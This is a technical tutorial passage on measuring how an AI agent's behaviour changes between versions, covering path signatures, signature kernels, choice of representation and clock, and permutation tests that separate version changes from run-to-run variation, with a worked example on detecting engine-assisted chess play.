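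The excursion does show up if the agent does something else in the middle. Suppose it takes the access, issues a refund and then gives the access up. With access on the horizontal axis and refunds on the vertical one, its path goes right, up and left, enclosing an area of 1. The area is 0 for an agent that only issues the refund.

A path is *tree-like* if removing all such excursions reduces it to a single point, like a walk along the branches of a tree and back. Two paths are *tree-like equivalent* if following one and then the other in reverse makes a tree-like path. Hambly and Lyons proved in 2010 that two paths of finite length have the same signature exactly when they are tree-like equivalent. The full signature therefore loses only the path's starting point, its speed and any exact retracing.

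Sources disagree about how often exact retracing happens. Barcelos, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Path Signatures for Diversity in Probabilistic Trajectory Optimisation*, consider it common in real data, for instance in cyclic movements. Toth and Oberhauser treat tree-like equivalence in real data as only a change of speed. Both can be right about different recordings, because noisy measurements rarely retrace their path exactly, but recordings of switches, permissions and grid cells often do.

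Running totals avoid the problem because they never decrease, so the path can't retrace itself. If the developer counts every type of action, different action sequences always have different full signatures, and the distance between signatures is a metric on sequences. If the signature is truncated or only some actions are counted, the distance is a pseudometric. Adding time as a coordinate also prevents retracing and makes pauses visible.

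### The signature kernel

The *signature kernel* of two paths is the inner product of their signatures, which means multiplying matching terms and adding the results,

$$k(X, Y) = \langle S(X), S(Y) \rangle.$$

It is enough to compute the distance, because

$$\lVert S(X) - S(Y) \rVert^2 = k(X,X) + k(Y,Y) - 2k(X,Y).$$

For the refund agents at depth two, each version's kernel with itself is $1 + 2 + 1.5 = 4.5$, where the terms are the leading 1, the first level and the second level. The kernel between the versions is $1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5$. The squared distance is $4.5 + 4.5 - 2 \times 3.5 = 2$, the same as before.

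A program can also compute the kernel without listing the terms, and this makes truncation unnecessary. Let $K(s,t)$ be the kernel between the part of $X$ up to time $s$ and the part of $Y$ up to time $t$. By Chen's identity, extending a path by a tiny step multiplies its signature by that step. Extending both paths therefore multiplies the inner product by the inner product of the two steps, which leads to the equation

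$$\frac{\partial^2 K}{\partial s\,\partial t} = \langle \dot X_s, \dot Y_t \rangle\, K, \qquad K(s,0) = K(0,t) = 1,$$

where the dots denote rates of change. For running totals, with each step lasting one unit of time, $\langle \dot X_s, \dot Y_t \rangle$ is 1 if both versions are taking the same action and 0 otherwise. A program solves the equation approximately by starting from the known edges and filling in a grid, much as it fills in the table for edit distance. The computation grows with the product of the two episode lengths, and the number of possible tools no longer causes an explosion of terms. For the refund agents, including all levels raises the distance from 1.41 to 1.81.

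*The Signature Kernel* (Lee and Oberhauser, 2023) explains when a truncated signature is a good approximation. The size of level $m$ is at most $\ell^m/m!$, where $\ell$ is the length of the path. This bound starts to fall only once $m$ exceeds $\ell$. For the four-step refund episode, with every action counted, the bound is largest at levels three and four. For a 50-step episode, it keeps rising until about level 50, but exact truncated algorithms can handle only about ten levels.

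Avoiding truncation doesn't always improve results. Lee and Oberhauser report that the best depth varies widely between datasets and can be as low as two. The full kernel can also grow so large that long episodes need scaling first. For an episode of 50 lookups in a row, the kernel of the path with itself is about $10^{42}$. Comparing 1,000 episodes from each version takes about two million kernel evaluations, whereas a truncated signature needs computing only once per episode.

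To compare versions instead of single episodes, a developer can average the signatures of each version's episodes. Suppose every episode has one check and one refund, and the old version checks before paying in 90% of episodes and the new one in 80%. Their average Lévy areas are then 0.4 and 0.3. If paths can't retrace themselves and their lengths have a fixed limit, the averages of all the signature terms together determine the distribution of paths. The distance between averages is the basis of a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy.

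Lee and Oberhauser warn that this result fails without a limit on the paths, but for most agents a cap on the number of steps provides that limit. Even with a cap, averages are sensitive to rare episodes. If an agent performs a lookup 40 times in one episode out of 100 and once in each of the others, the average of $S^{LL}$ rises from 0.5 to about 8.5.

### Engine help in chess

A natural use of signatures is to detect chess players who secretly consult an engine, a program that plays better than any human. A careful cheat might ask for help only in difficult positions and play worse elsewhere, so the averages look normal. The standard detection system, which Kenneth Regan developed and the international chess federation uses, counts how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice. It compares this count with a prediction based on the player's skill and the positions. *Chess Signatures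 of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) examines whether signatures can detect help that such a count misses.

They describe a game as a path with four coordinates, which they call channels:

- the move number, divided by the length of the game
- the complexity of the position, measured by how much the engine's evaluations of its best moves differ
- the quality of the move, measured by how much worse it is than the engine's best move
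- the running total of moves that match the engine's first choice

Complexity and quality enter as current values and only the matches as a running total. Turk and Polson use a depth of two and keep the six Lévy areas. The one that matters most is the area between complexity $c$ and quality $q$. Apart from a correction for the endpoints, it is

$$A^{cq} = \tfrac12 \sum_t (c_{t-1}q_t - c_t q_{t-1}),$$

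which is positive if good moves tend to follow difficult positions.

The players are simulated. In each game of 40 analysed moves, complexity varies randomly, and the program generates quality by the rule

$$q_t = -(1-\theta)\,c_t + 1.4\,\theta\, c_{t-1} + \text{noise}.$$

At $\theta = 0$, the player is honest and plays worse in complex positions. As $\theta$ increases, quality improves one move after complexity rises, representing a player who consults the engine at difficult moments. Turk and Polson kept the overall rate of engine matches comparable between the two groups.

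The test measures how far a game's six areas are from the average of 800 honest games, allowing for how much honest games vary, and converts this distance into a factor. A game more extreme than 99% of honest games gets a factor of 4.45, and a typical game gets about 0.64. The test multiplies the factors over successive games and flags the player if the product reaches 100. For an honest player, the average factor is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%, however many games they play. This guarantee assumes that the games are independent and that the 800 games represent the player's honest play.

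Turk and Polson simulated 400 matches of up to 60 games for each level of help. The single-game score in the table is the probability that an assisted game looks more unusual than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance. Power is the share of assisted matches that the test flagged.

| Help ($\theta$) | Single-game score | Power | Median games until flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.008 | – |
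| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.025 | – |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 27 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 14 |

The test flagged none of the 400 honest matches. The figure of 0.98 applies only to the most blatant help. The test missed just over half of the assisted matches at $\theta = 0.50$ and nearly all of them at 0.30 and 0.15. In another simulation, the player took the engine's advice on a fixed number of moves per game, always after the most difficult positions. Over 40 games, the test had almost no power when the player took advice on five or fewer of the 40 moves in each game. Its power was 0.79 for 12 moves and 1.00 for 20.

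### Same totals, different order

The most relevant experiment for comparing agents keeps the totals fixed. Turk and Polson simulated honest games with the published average accuracy of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. They then rearranged the quality and match records within each game so that the best moves fell on the hardest positions. The rearrangement left the average loss per move unchanged at 4.27 hundredths of a pawn, the match rate at 47.2% and Regan's score at −1.05. Regan's score therefore could not separate the two sets of games, and scored exactly 0.5 on single games.

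The average Lévy area between complexity and quality rose from 0.03 to 0.18. The signature test had a single-game score of 0.75. Over 40 games, it flagged 61% of the rearranged matches and 0.3% of the honest ones. Its single-game score was about the same in games simulated at the level of Awonder Liang, a weaker grandmaster.

Turk and Polson prove that the rearrangement preserves any statistic computed from the complexities and from the separate lists of qualities and matches. Other simple statistics do change, such as the correlation between complexity and quality, which depends on which move belongs to which position. That correlation might therefore detect the same cheat without a signature. In the original simulation at $\theta = 0.5$, the area between complexity and quality alone had a single-game score of 0.619, compared with 0.624 for all six areas, so the other five added very little.

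Totals are still needed alongside measures of order. When simulated players got a little help on every move, a detector based on two totals, match rate and average quality, had a perfect single-game score, while the signature detector scored 0.59. For rearranged games, the totals detector scored 0.49 and the signature detector 0.95. A detector that used both scored 0.99 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. A developer comparing agent versions has the same reason to report changes in action counts alongside changes in order.

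All these results come from simulations, even where Turk and Polson matched the averages to those of real players. They designed the assisted players to differ from honest ones in exactly the delay that the Lévy area measures. The high power shows that the test works when that pattern is present, but real cheats may behave differently. Turk and Polson studied chess and did not test a comparison between versions of an agent, which would use the old agent's episodes as the reference and score the new agent's episodes against them.

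### Uses on learned agents

*Explorative Imitation Learning* (Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) applies signatures to learned agents. Its method trains an agent to copy an expert from the expert's states, without its actions or any reward. In each round of training, a second network receives the signatures of the agent's and the expert's trajectories and learns to tell them apart. The agent's trajectories that this network classifies as the expert's become extra training data. Signatures suit this purpose because they have the same number of terms for trajectories of any length.

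Gavenski and colleagues also tracked the distance between the agent's and the expert's signatures over the first 200 rounds on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They scaled this distance to be 0 for the expert and 1 for an agent acting at random. The agent started above 1, further from the expert than the random agent, and moved closer as its performance improved.

This comes close to measuring change between versions, since each round of training produces a new version. But every distance is to the expert, which only bounds the distance between two rounds. If one trajectory is at distance 0.8 from the expert's and another is at 0.5, the triangle inequality puts the distance between them anywhere from 0.3 to 1.3. Measuring that distance directly would only require comparing the two signatures.

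Barcelos and colleagues use the signature kernel in robot planning, which does not involve a learned policy. Their program improves many candidate routes at once and uses the kernel to push similar routes apart, so they don't all converge on the same solution. In their tests, this led to better average scores than competing methods. This result is some evidence that signature distances capture useful differences between routes, but neither this study nor the one on imitation measures the change from one version of an agent to the next.

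A developer can simply count the episodes that break a known rule, such as checking before paying. A signature may be more useful when nobody knows which order has changed, because its second level covers every pair of recorded actions. The developer can then read the episodes behind the pairs with the largest differences.

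## Choosing what to record and which clock to use

Any distance between episodes is computed from their records, which are always incomplete. A refund agent's log may contain only tool names, or also the arguments of each call, the changes to the database and the time of each event. The developer then encodes the log, for example as a list of names or as a path. This encoding, called the *representation*, limits which differences any distance can show.

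Let $\Phi(\tau)$ be the representation of a trajectory $\tau$. If two trajectories have the same representation, every distance computed from it is 0. A coarser representation can also hide differences between whole versions. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the distributions that researchers compare: actions in a single state, visits to states and actions, whole trajectories, and trajectories after a map such as $\Phi$. The total variation distance between two versions is the largest difference in the probability they give to the same event. Any event defined by $\Phi(\tau)$ is also an event defined by $\tau$, so a coarser representation cannot increase this distance.

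A representation can also be too detailed. If it includes a new random request number for every call, no two calls match, and the normalised edit distance is 1 even between two runs of the same version.

### Tool names, exact calls and categories

Suppose both versions of the refund agent make the calls L P R M on the same order, but the old version looks up the customer "Alice" and the new one looks up "alice". The normalised edit distance is 0 on tool names and 0.25 on exact calls, because one call in four differs. If the developer first converts customer names to lower case, the distance on exact calls is also 0.

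*Canonicalisation* means converting different spellings of the same value to one standard form. Lower case is a suitable standard if the customer database ignores case, but not for passwords or for file names on most Linux systems. The developer can number random identifiers in order of appearance, so that "refund 8731" becomes "refund 1" in every episode and reuse of the same identifier is still visible. Names in the log also need a standard form. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which combines 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks, maps all aliases of a model, harness or task to one identifier.

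shadow-diff once compared only tool names and argument names. It therefore returned 0 when one version deleted the user "alice" and the other deleted "bob". The tool now adds a short code computed from the argument values. It also sorts the argument names, so their order has no effect, but it leaves letter case alone.

The table compares L P R M with six new episodes on an order that qualifies for a €50 refund. The functional categories are read (L and P), pay (R) and send (M).

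| Change in the new episode | Tool names | Exact calls | Categories | Final refund record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "alice" for "Alice" | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | same |
| Pays €60 instead of €50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | different |
| Rewords the message | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | same |
| Uses a renamed refund tool | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | same |
| Repeats the lookup instead of checking the policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | same |
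| Refunds before checking the policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | same |

Comparing exact calls detects all six changes but gives five of them the same value. Comparing categories of calls correctly shows no difference for the renamed tool, but it also fails to detect the skipped policy check, because a second lookup still counts as a read.

Categories are most useful when two harnesses offer different tools. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) mapped 184 patterns of tool calls and shell commands to six categories, so that running `grep` and using a dedicated search tool both count as exploration. On 500 hand-labelled steps, their program agreed with the human labels with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program failed to recognise a median of 0.4% of actions per configuration, but 65% in the worst case. A developer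 comparing versions should check the share of unrecognised actions in each, because a newly added tool is especially likely to be missing from the list of patterns.

A language model can also assign the categories. *ATLAS* (2026) uses one to propose labels for actions and observations and then merge labels with similar meanings. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) uses one to label the intent behind each step, on the grounds that different models take different steps but go through fairly stable stages. The labelling can itself create differences, because the same technique can get different labels if the model sees two trajectories separately. *Skill Transfer* (2026) therefore labels both together. For a long series of releases, a fixed list of labels is more practical than labelling in pairs. Labelling the same episodes twice then shows how much of a distance comes from the labeller.

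Another option is to record which data each tool call uses. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts logs into graphs that link tool calls to their inputs and outputs. Two independent lookups produce the same graph in either order. The graph links a refund to the policy check if the refund amount came from that check, so a refund issued before the check has no such link. However, a log may not show whether the model used text it had read.

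### Text embeddings

A *text embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It suits messages and written reasoning, which have no fixed vocabulary. The embedding should change little when a message is reworded, but it may also change little when €50 becomes €500.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose using embeddings to monitor agents at financial institutions. They average the embeddings of an agent's stated reasoning over approved runs and do the same for recent runs. Their drift measure is one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. They tested it on synthetic vectors instead of real text, so the test does not show how well embeddings capture changes in reasoning. They also point out that a model's stated reasoning does not always faithfully reflect how it reached its answer.

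An update to the agent's language model can shift all these embeddings at once, even if the new model differs only in writing style. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require a new baseline after every such update. A developer who wants to measure the update still needs the old baseline, but should also compare actions before concluding that the reasoning changed.

Updating the embedding model causes a different problem. Suppose the old model represents a sentence as (1, 0) and the new one represents it as (0, 1). The cosine distance between them is 1, even though the text is identical. Distances between embeddings from different models are meaningless, even though distances within each model may still be valid. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend fixing the embedding model's version and recomputing every baseline if it changes. Developers can only recompute the baselines if they have kept the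 original texts. The same precaution applies to a language model that assigns categories.

### Comparing agents by the states they visit

In the Doorway maze described earlier, a distance between action choices could fail to show that two policies moved differently. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, show the same failure in a similar maze. In two other mazes, they show that this distance can be high even when the policies move alike. In one, both policies wander in much the same way once the outcome of each move is random enough. In the other, the policies differ only in cells that neither can reach. The distance between the distributions of visited cells reflects how differently the policies move in all three mazes.

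For robots with many sensors, such distributions are hard to estimate. Dividing each of 24 sensor values into ten ranges gives $10^{24}$ cells, and this approach ran out of memory in their tests. Kanervisto and colleagues propose *policy supervectors*, a method borrowed from speaker recognition:

1. Run every policy for a number of episodes and pool all the visited states.
2. Fit a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped clusters to the pooled states. Cluster $k$ has weight $w_k$, mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$.
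3. For each policy, move each mean towards the average $E_k$ of the policy's own states in that cluster, $\hat\mu_k = \alpha_k E_k + (1-\alpha_k)\mu_k$. Here $\alpha_k = n_k/(n_k + 16)$, where $n_k$ is the number of those states, so 48 states move the mean three quarters of the way.
4. Compute the distance between policies $i$ and $j$ as
$$\tfrac12 \sum_k w_k\, (\hat\mu_k^i - \hat\mu_k^j)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (\hat\mu_k^i - \hat\mu_k^j).$$

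The method adjusts only the means, so it can miss a change in how often a policy visits a region. Suppose there are two rooms with one cluster each, and two policies that spread out in the same way within each room. One policy spends 90% of its time in the first room, and the other spends 10% there. Within each room, both policies' averages equal the pooled mean, so the distance is 0. Kanervisto and colleagues mention that the method could also adjust the weights, which would show this change.

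A test of supervectors used five simple control tasks, with 100 saved policies from each of three training runs per task. With few episodes, supervector distances based on 64 clusters were more stable than distances based on a single bell curve or on classifier networks. The supervector distances also tended to grow with the difference in reward, which shows that the method responds to change but not how well it separates policies with the same reward.

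Kanervisto and colleagues also measured distances between successive policies during training. They compared PPO with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which does not limit how far each update moves the policy. They saved 50 policies per run and added up the 49 distances between neighbours. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, the total averaged 11.3 for PPO with its usual limit and 61.8 for A2C. On the spacecraft simulation LunarLander, the totals were 9.7 for PPO and 29.4 for A2C, although A2C trained for only a fifth as many steps. The algorithms also had different learning rates, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. Behaviour generally changed most early in training, when rewards were low.

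These totals depend on how often the researchers saved a policy, because the formula squares the shifts in the means. If a policy moves steadily in one direction, saving it twice as often halves the total. In *How does Your RL Agent Explore?*, Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by using a Wasserstein distance, which satisfies the triangle inequality. They apply it to how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, giving less weight to later steps.

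Nkhumise and colleagues add up the distances between successive policies and divide the total by the direct distance from the first policy to the last. If four successive policies lie on a line at positions 0, 2, 1 and 4, the total is 6 and the direct distance is 4, so the ratio is 1.5. They also calculate the share of movement that brings the policy closer to the final one, which is 5/6 here. For a series of releases, a high ratio would show that the changes did not all lead in one direction.

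For a software agent, the visited states could be snapshots of its files or database after each call during a live run. Visit counts ignore order, so a robot that visits the kitchen before the hall can get the same counts as one that visits the hall first.

### Current values and running totals

When the representation is a path, the developer must also decide how to turn each quantity into a coordinate. Turk and Polson distinguish *levels*, which are current values, from *flows*, which are running totals. For a coding agent, the number of failing tests is a level and the number of edits so far is a flow.

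Suppose two versions of a coding agent each start with three failing tests, make two edits and end with none. After the first edit, the old version has five failing tests and the new one has one. Recorded as a level, the count goes 3, 5, 0 in the old version and 3, 1, 0 in the new one, so the first-level signature term is −3 for both. If this is the only coordinate, all higher terms agree too, because a path on a line can only turn by retracing itself. Recorded as a flow, the coordinate is a running total that starts at 0 and goes to 3, 8, 8 in the old version and 3, 4, 4 in the new one, so the first-level terms are 8 and 4.

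If the path records the level, adding the step number as a second coordinate also makes the difference visible, but in the second-level terms. The integral of the change in failing tests over the steps is 0.5 for the old version and −3.5 for the new one. Turk and Polson call the average loss per move in chess a first-level term, which is true only if the path records move quality as a flow. Their path records it as a level, so the first-level term is the quality of the last move minus that of the first.

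Turning a level into a flow can also weaken a signal. In the chess study, the Lévy area between difficulty and quality compares neighbouring moves if the two are treated as levels, but every pair of moves in the game if they are treated as flows. A game of 40 moves has 780 pairs, of which only 39 are neighbours, so the other pairs can obscure the pattern. Turk and Polson report that such a switch diluted the signal across higher-order terms, but they give no figures.

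A running total usually suits events such as refunds and edits, while a current value suits conditions such as a robot's position. Recording both helps with permissions, because a permission that an agent takes and later gives back still appears in the count of grants.

### Steps, tokens, seconds and distance

A record also needs a clock, along which the developer lays out the events.

| Clock | What it suits | Why it can mislead |
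|---|---|---|
| Step number | The order of decisions | Harnesses define a step differently |
| Tokens | The amount of text the model reads or writes | Two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens |
| Seconds | Delays that users notice | Server load and hardware affect it |
| Distance travelled | A robot's route | The clock stops when the robot does |

In most of the coding harnesses that Ma and colleagues studied, a step is one call to the model, but in Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of stages, it is a whole stage, such as finding the faulty code. Ma and colleagues therefore avoid comparing step counts between the two designs.

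Dividing the step number by the episode's length gives every episode a clock that runs from 0 to 1. This helps compare what happens early and late in an episode, but it hides the episode's length. If a new version does every action twice in a row, its actions fall at much the same points on this clock as the old version's, so the developer should report the number of steps separately.

It is often right to ignore speed. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (Tóth, 2024) notes that people pronounce the same word at different speeds, whereas timing can matter in financial data. Similarly, a slower server doesn't necessarily change an agent's decisions, but if the customer has to wait an hour for a refund, the delay is part of the behaviour.

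Ignoring speed can also hide a loop. Suppose a coding agent keeps alternating between editing and testing without making progress, and each action has a coordinate that shows whether the agent is currently doing it. The path goes back and forth along one line, so thirty rounds have the same signature as one. A loop through three different actions encloses an area, so it does affect the signature. Using running totals as coordinates, or adding a time coordinate, would show both loops.

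Tóth adds time to a path as the coordinate $\tau t$, where $t$ is the time and $\tau$ (here a number, not a trajectory) sets the sensitivity to it. At $\tau = 0$, the signature ignores speed. For example, suppose the old version of a refund agent spends one minute on the policy check and then one on the refund. One new version waits an hour between the two steps, and another does them in the opposite order. The table shows how each new version's distance from the old one changes as $\tau$ increases, using depth-two signatures of time and the two running totals.

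| $\tau$ (per minute) | Waits an hour | Refunds before checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1,923 | 2.45 |

At $\tau = 1$, a distance this large gives almost no information about the order of the actions. Tóth treats $\tau$ as a parameter that a program can learn from labelled examples, but a developer comparing two versions usually has no such labels. The developer can instead choose a delay that should count as much as a particular reordering and solve for $\tau$. In this example, $\tau = 0.013$ gives an hour's wait about the same weight as the early refund.

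### Scaling the coordinates

The units of the other coordinates matter too. Multiplying every coordinate by $\lambda$ multiplies each level-$m$ signature term by $\lambda^m$. With plain counts, swapping the check and the refund changes the second level by 1.41, while leaving out the check changes the first level by 1. If the developer divides all counts by four, these changes become 0.09 and 0.25, so the order of actions has much less weight relative to their number.

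The bound $\ell^m/m!$ given earlier also keeps the higher signature terms of a short path small. In *SOTS Signature-based Optimal Transport Selection*, Akhmouch and Jauer (2026) multiply each level-$m$ term by $m!$ so that the lower levels do not dominate the distance. This works well if $\ell$ is close to 1. But for a path of length 4, the multiplication changes the limits for the first four levels from 4, 8, 10.7 and 10.7 to 4, 16, 64 and 256, so the highest level dominates instead. Akhmouch and Jauer used only two levels, where the correction only doubles the second-level terms. For signatures with more levels, the developer should scale the path down before multiplying.

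Both versions need the same scale factors. If the developer instead divides each episode by its own length, doubling every action leaves the signature unchanged, as it does the action shares. The developer can set the factors from the spread of values in the old version's episodes, but must choose a factor by hand for any tool the old version never used, because its values have no spread.

### A procedure for choosing

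A developer can make these choices in four steps, before comparing the versions:

1. **State the invariances.** List the changes that should give a distance of 0, such as letter case in customer names or a short server delay. Then list those that must not, such as a different amount, a second refund or a missing policy check.
2. **Test them on made-up pairs.** Copy a recorded episode, change one thing and compute the distance. shadow-diff's own tests include both kinds of pair: reordering the arguments must give 0, and deleting "bob" instead of "alice" must give more than 0. With only the first kind, a measure that always returned 0 would pass.
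3. **Fix the settings.** Write down the list of categories, the version of any embedding or labelling model, the clock and the scale factors. This prevents the developer from picking whichever settings give the most convenient answer.
4. **Report at least two representations.** One should be coarse and one fine. If tool names agree but exact calls differ, the arguments changed. If categories agree but tool names differ, the new version used different tools for the same kinds of action. If actions differ but visited states agree, the different actions had the same recorded effects.

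## Separating a version change from run-to-run variation

Suppose a developer runs the old and the new refund agent once each on every test task and gets an average normalised edit distance of 0.20 between them. This number means little by itself, because two runs of the old version might also be 0.20 apart. The developer first needs to know how much each version varies between runs on the same task.

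### How far a version is from itself

Yagubyan measured run-to-run variation by having six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each do 19 office tasks ten times, which produced 1,140 trajectories. One task was to find a contact's address and send an email. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models, which ran at a temperature of 1.0.

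Tool sequences from two runs of the same version had an average normalised edit distance of 0.13, or a similarity of 0.87. For arguments, Yagubyan compared the calls at the same step and divided the number of shared argument values by the number of distinct ones. This *argument consistency* averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly, so a developer who compared exact texts would find a difference nearly every time, even without an update.

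The variation also depends on the model and the task, so no single allowance for noise would suit all cases. Tool-sequence similarity was 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. By task type, it was 0.79 on deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.89 on the other tasks.

When two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests monitoring only the first two calls. However, even the tasks labelled hard averaged just three calls, so few differences could have started later.

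Yagubyan also found that consistency was linked to correctness. Where a model's tool-sequence similarity on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Difficult tasks may cause both variation and failure, so this does not show that variation causes failure. Argument consistency had no significant correlation with correctness, perhaps because many differences were harmless, such as a change of letter case, rather than serious, such as a wrong refund amount.

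Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied much longer episodes. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The difference between single runs of two equally good versions therefore has a standard deviation of $1.5\sqrt2 = 2.1$ points, so an apparent gain of two points could easily be noise.

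The trajectories diverged almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, the median first difference under the simpler harness came at the fifth token, about 0.5% of the way through.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model always choose its most probable token, which in theory removes all randomness. But rounding errors depend on how the server groups and divides its calculations, and a tiny error can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. Setting the temperature to 0 moved the median point at which DeepSWE-preview's runs first differed from token 5 to token 56, but the standard deviation of the scores did not fall for any of the six pairs of model and harness.

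In one case at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to Django, a web framework. One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its patch in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

A lower temperature can also change how well an agent works. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. If a developer tests an agent at 0 and deploys it at 1.0, the tested version therefore differs from the deployed one.

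### Subtracting the variation within each version

Let $B$ be the average distance between a run of the old version and an independent run of the new one on the same task. Let $W_{\text{old}}$ and $W_{\text{new}}$ be the average distances between two independent runs of the same version. The corrected difference is

$$\Delta = 2B - W_{\text{old}} - W_{\text{new}}.$$

To see where this formula comes from, represent each run by one number, such as its count of tool calls, and take the squared difference as the distance. Let the two versions have means $\mu_o$ and $\mu_n$ and variances $\sigma_o^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$. The average squared difference between two independent numbers is the squared difference of their means plus both variances, so

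$$B = (\mu_o - \mu_n)^2 + \sigma_o^2 + \sigma_n^2, \qquad W_{\text{old}} = 2\sigma_o^2, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = 2\sigma_n^2.$$

Substituting these gives $\Delta = 2(\mu_o - \mu_n)^2$. The variances cancel, leaving only the difference between the versions' means. $B$ counts twice because a pair of runs from different versions includes each version's variance once, while a pair from the same version includes its variance twice. The same algebra works for lists of numbers, such as signatures, if we use squared straight-line distances.

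Now suppose the average normalised edit distance is 0.20 between the versions and 0.13 within each. Then

$$\Delta = 2 \times 0.20 - 0.13 - 0.13 = 0.14.$$

A pair of runs from different versions is 0.07 further apart than a pair from the same version. $\Delta$ is twice this difference, or 0.14, but this does not mean that 14% of the steps changed.

Subtracting only the old version's variation can mislead if the update made the agent more or less predictable. In the earlier example, the old refund agent checks the policy first with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.8. Two independent runs disagree 26% of the time if they come from different versions, 18% if both come from the old version and 32% if both come from the new one. Subtracting only the old version's figure from the 26% gives 0.08 and subtracting only the new one's gives −0.06, while the full formula gives 0.02.

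The within-version averages must exclude comparisons of a run with itself, which always give 0. With five runs, these make up 5 of the 25 comparisons, so including them would lower an average of 0.13 to 0.104. Two identical versions would then appear to have a $\Delta$ of 0.052. Excluding self-comparisons makes the estimate correct on average, though it can be slightly negative by chance.

### Testing with shuffled labels

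Even if an update changes nothing, the estimate of $\Delta$ will rarely be exactly 0. A *permutation test* shows how large it tends to be by chance:

1. Run both versions several times on each task, compute $\Delta$ for each task and average the results.
2. Within each task, pool the runs and assign the labels "old" and "new" again at random, keeping the number of each the same.
3. Compute the average $\Delta$ for the shuffled labels.
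4. Repeat the shuffle 999 times. The p-value is one plus the number of shuffles that reach the original $\Delta$, divided by 1,000.

If 11 shuffles reach 0.14, the p-value is $12/1000 = 0.012$. When the update has no effect, the original labels are as likely as any shuffled ones, so the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This bound holds for any choice of distance.

The shuffle has to stay within each task. Otherwise, some shuffles would give one version more of the long or vague tasks, and the differences between tasks would hide the effect of the update.

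A single task with few runs cannot produce strong evidence. With two runs per version, there are six ways to assign the version labels to the four runs. Swapping the two labels leaves $\Delta$ unchanged, so the six assignments give only three distinct groupings, and the p-value cannot be below one third. Ten such tasks have $6^{10}$ possible assignments, or about 60 million.

The version labels must also be interchangeable if the versions are the same. If the old version ran on Monday and the new one on Wednesday, when a search tool was failing, the test may detect the tool failure instead of a change in the agent. Alternating the two versions' runs avoids this. Versions that share random seeds need a different test, because shared seeds reduce $B$ without reducing the variation within each version.

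### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

The permutation test shows whether the versions differ on the tasks tested, not whether they would differ on other tasks of the same kind.

Suppose $\Delta$ is 1.4 on one of ten tasks and 0 on the other nine, so the average is 0.14. Enough runs would show that the versions differ on that one task. But $\Delta$ has a standard deviation of 0.44 across the tasks, so the standard error of the average is $0.44/\sqrt{10} = 0.14$. The average is only one standard error above 0, which is weak evidence about how the versions would differ on an eleventh task.

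With $n$ tasks and $r$ runs per version on each, the variance of the average is roughly

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{tasks}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{r}\right).$$

More runs of each task reduce only the second term. Treating 100 runs of each of ten tasks as 1,000 independent results would make the standard error far too small, because all runs of a task share that task's peculiarities.

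Raj, Krishna and colleagues take this into account in *Consistency as a Testable Property* (2026). They compute a statistic like $\Delta$ for each task, average it over the tasks and divide the average by its standard error across tasks. They use it to compare an agent's runs on original tasks with its runs on altered ones, such as reworded instructions, but the calculation would be the same for two versions. They judge the result against a normal distribution, which requires many tasks. Two of their three benchmarks had 500 tasks and the third had 64.

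### When a real change gives zero

A permutation test limits false alarms whichever distance measure is used, but with some measures it misses large changes. Suppose the old refund agent does L P R M and P L R M equally often, while the new one does L P L R M and P L P R M equally often. The two versions never produce the same sequence.

Each old sequence is one insertion away from each new one, so the average edit distance between the versions is 1. The two old sequences are 2 apart, and two runs of the old version differ half the time, so the average within the old version is also 1. The same is true for the new version. Therefore $\Delta = 2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. With normalised edit distance, $\Delta$ is −0.05, and the test would miss this change however many times the developer ran it.

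*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, avoids negative values. It considers many functions $f$ that turn a trajectory into a number, and finds the largest difference between the two versions' averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_f \big|\mathbb{E} f(X) - \mathbb{E} f(Y)\big|,$$

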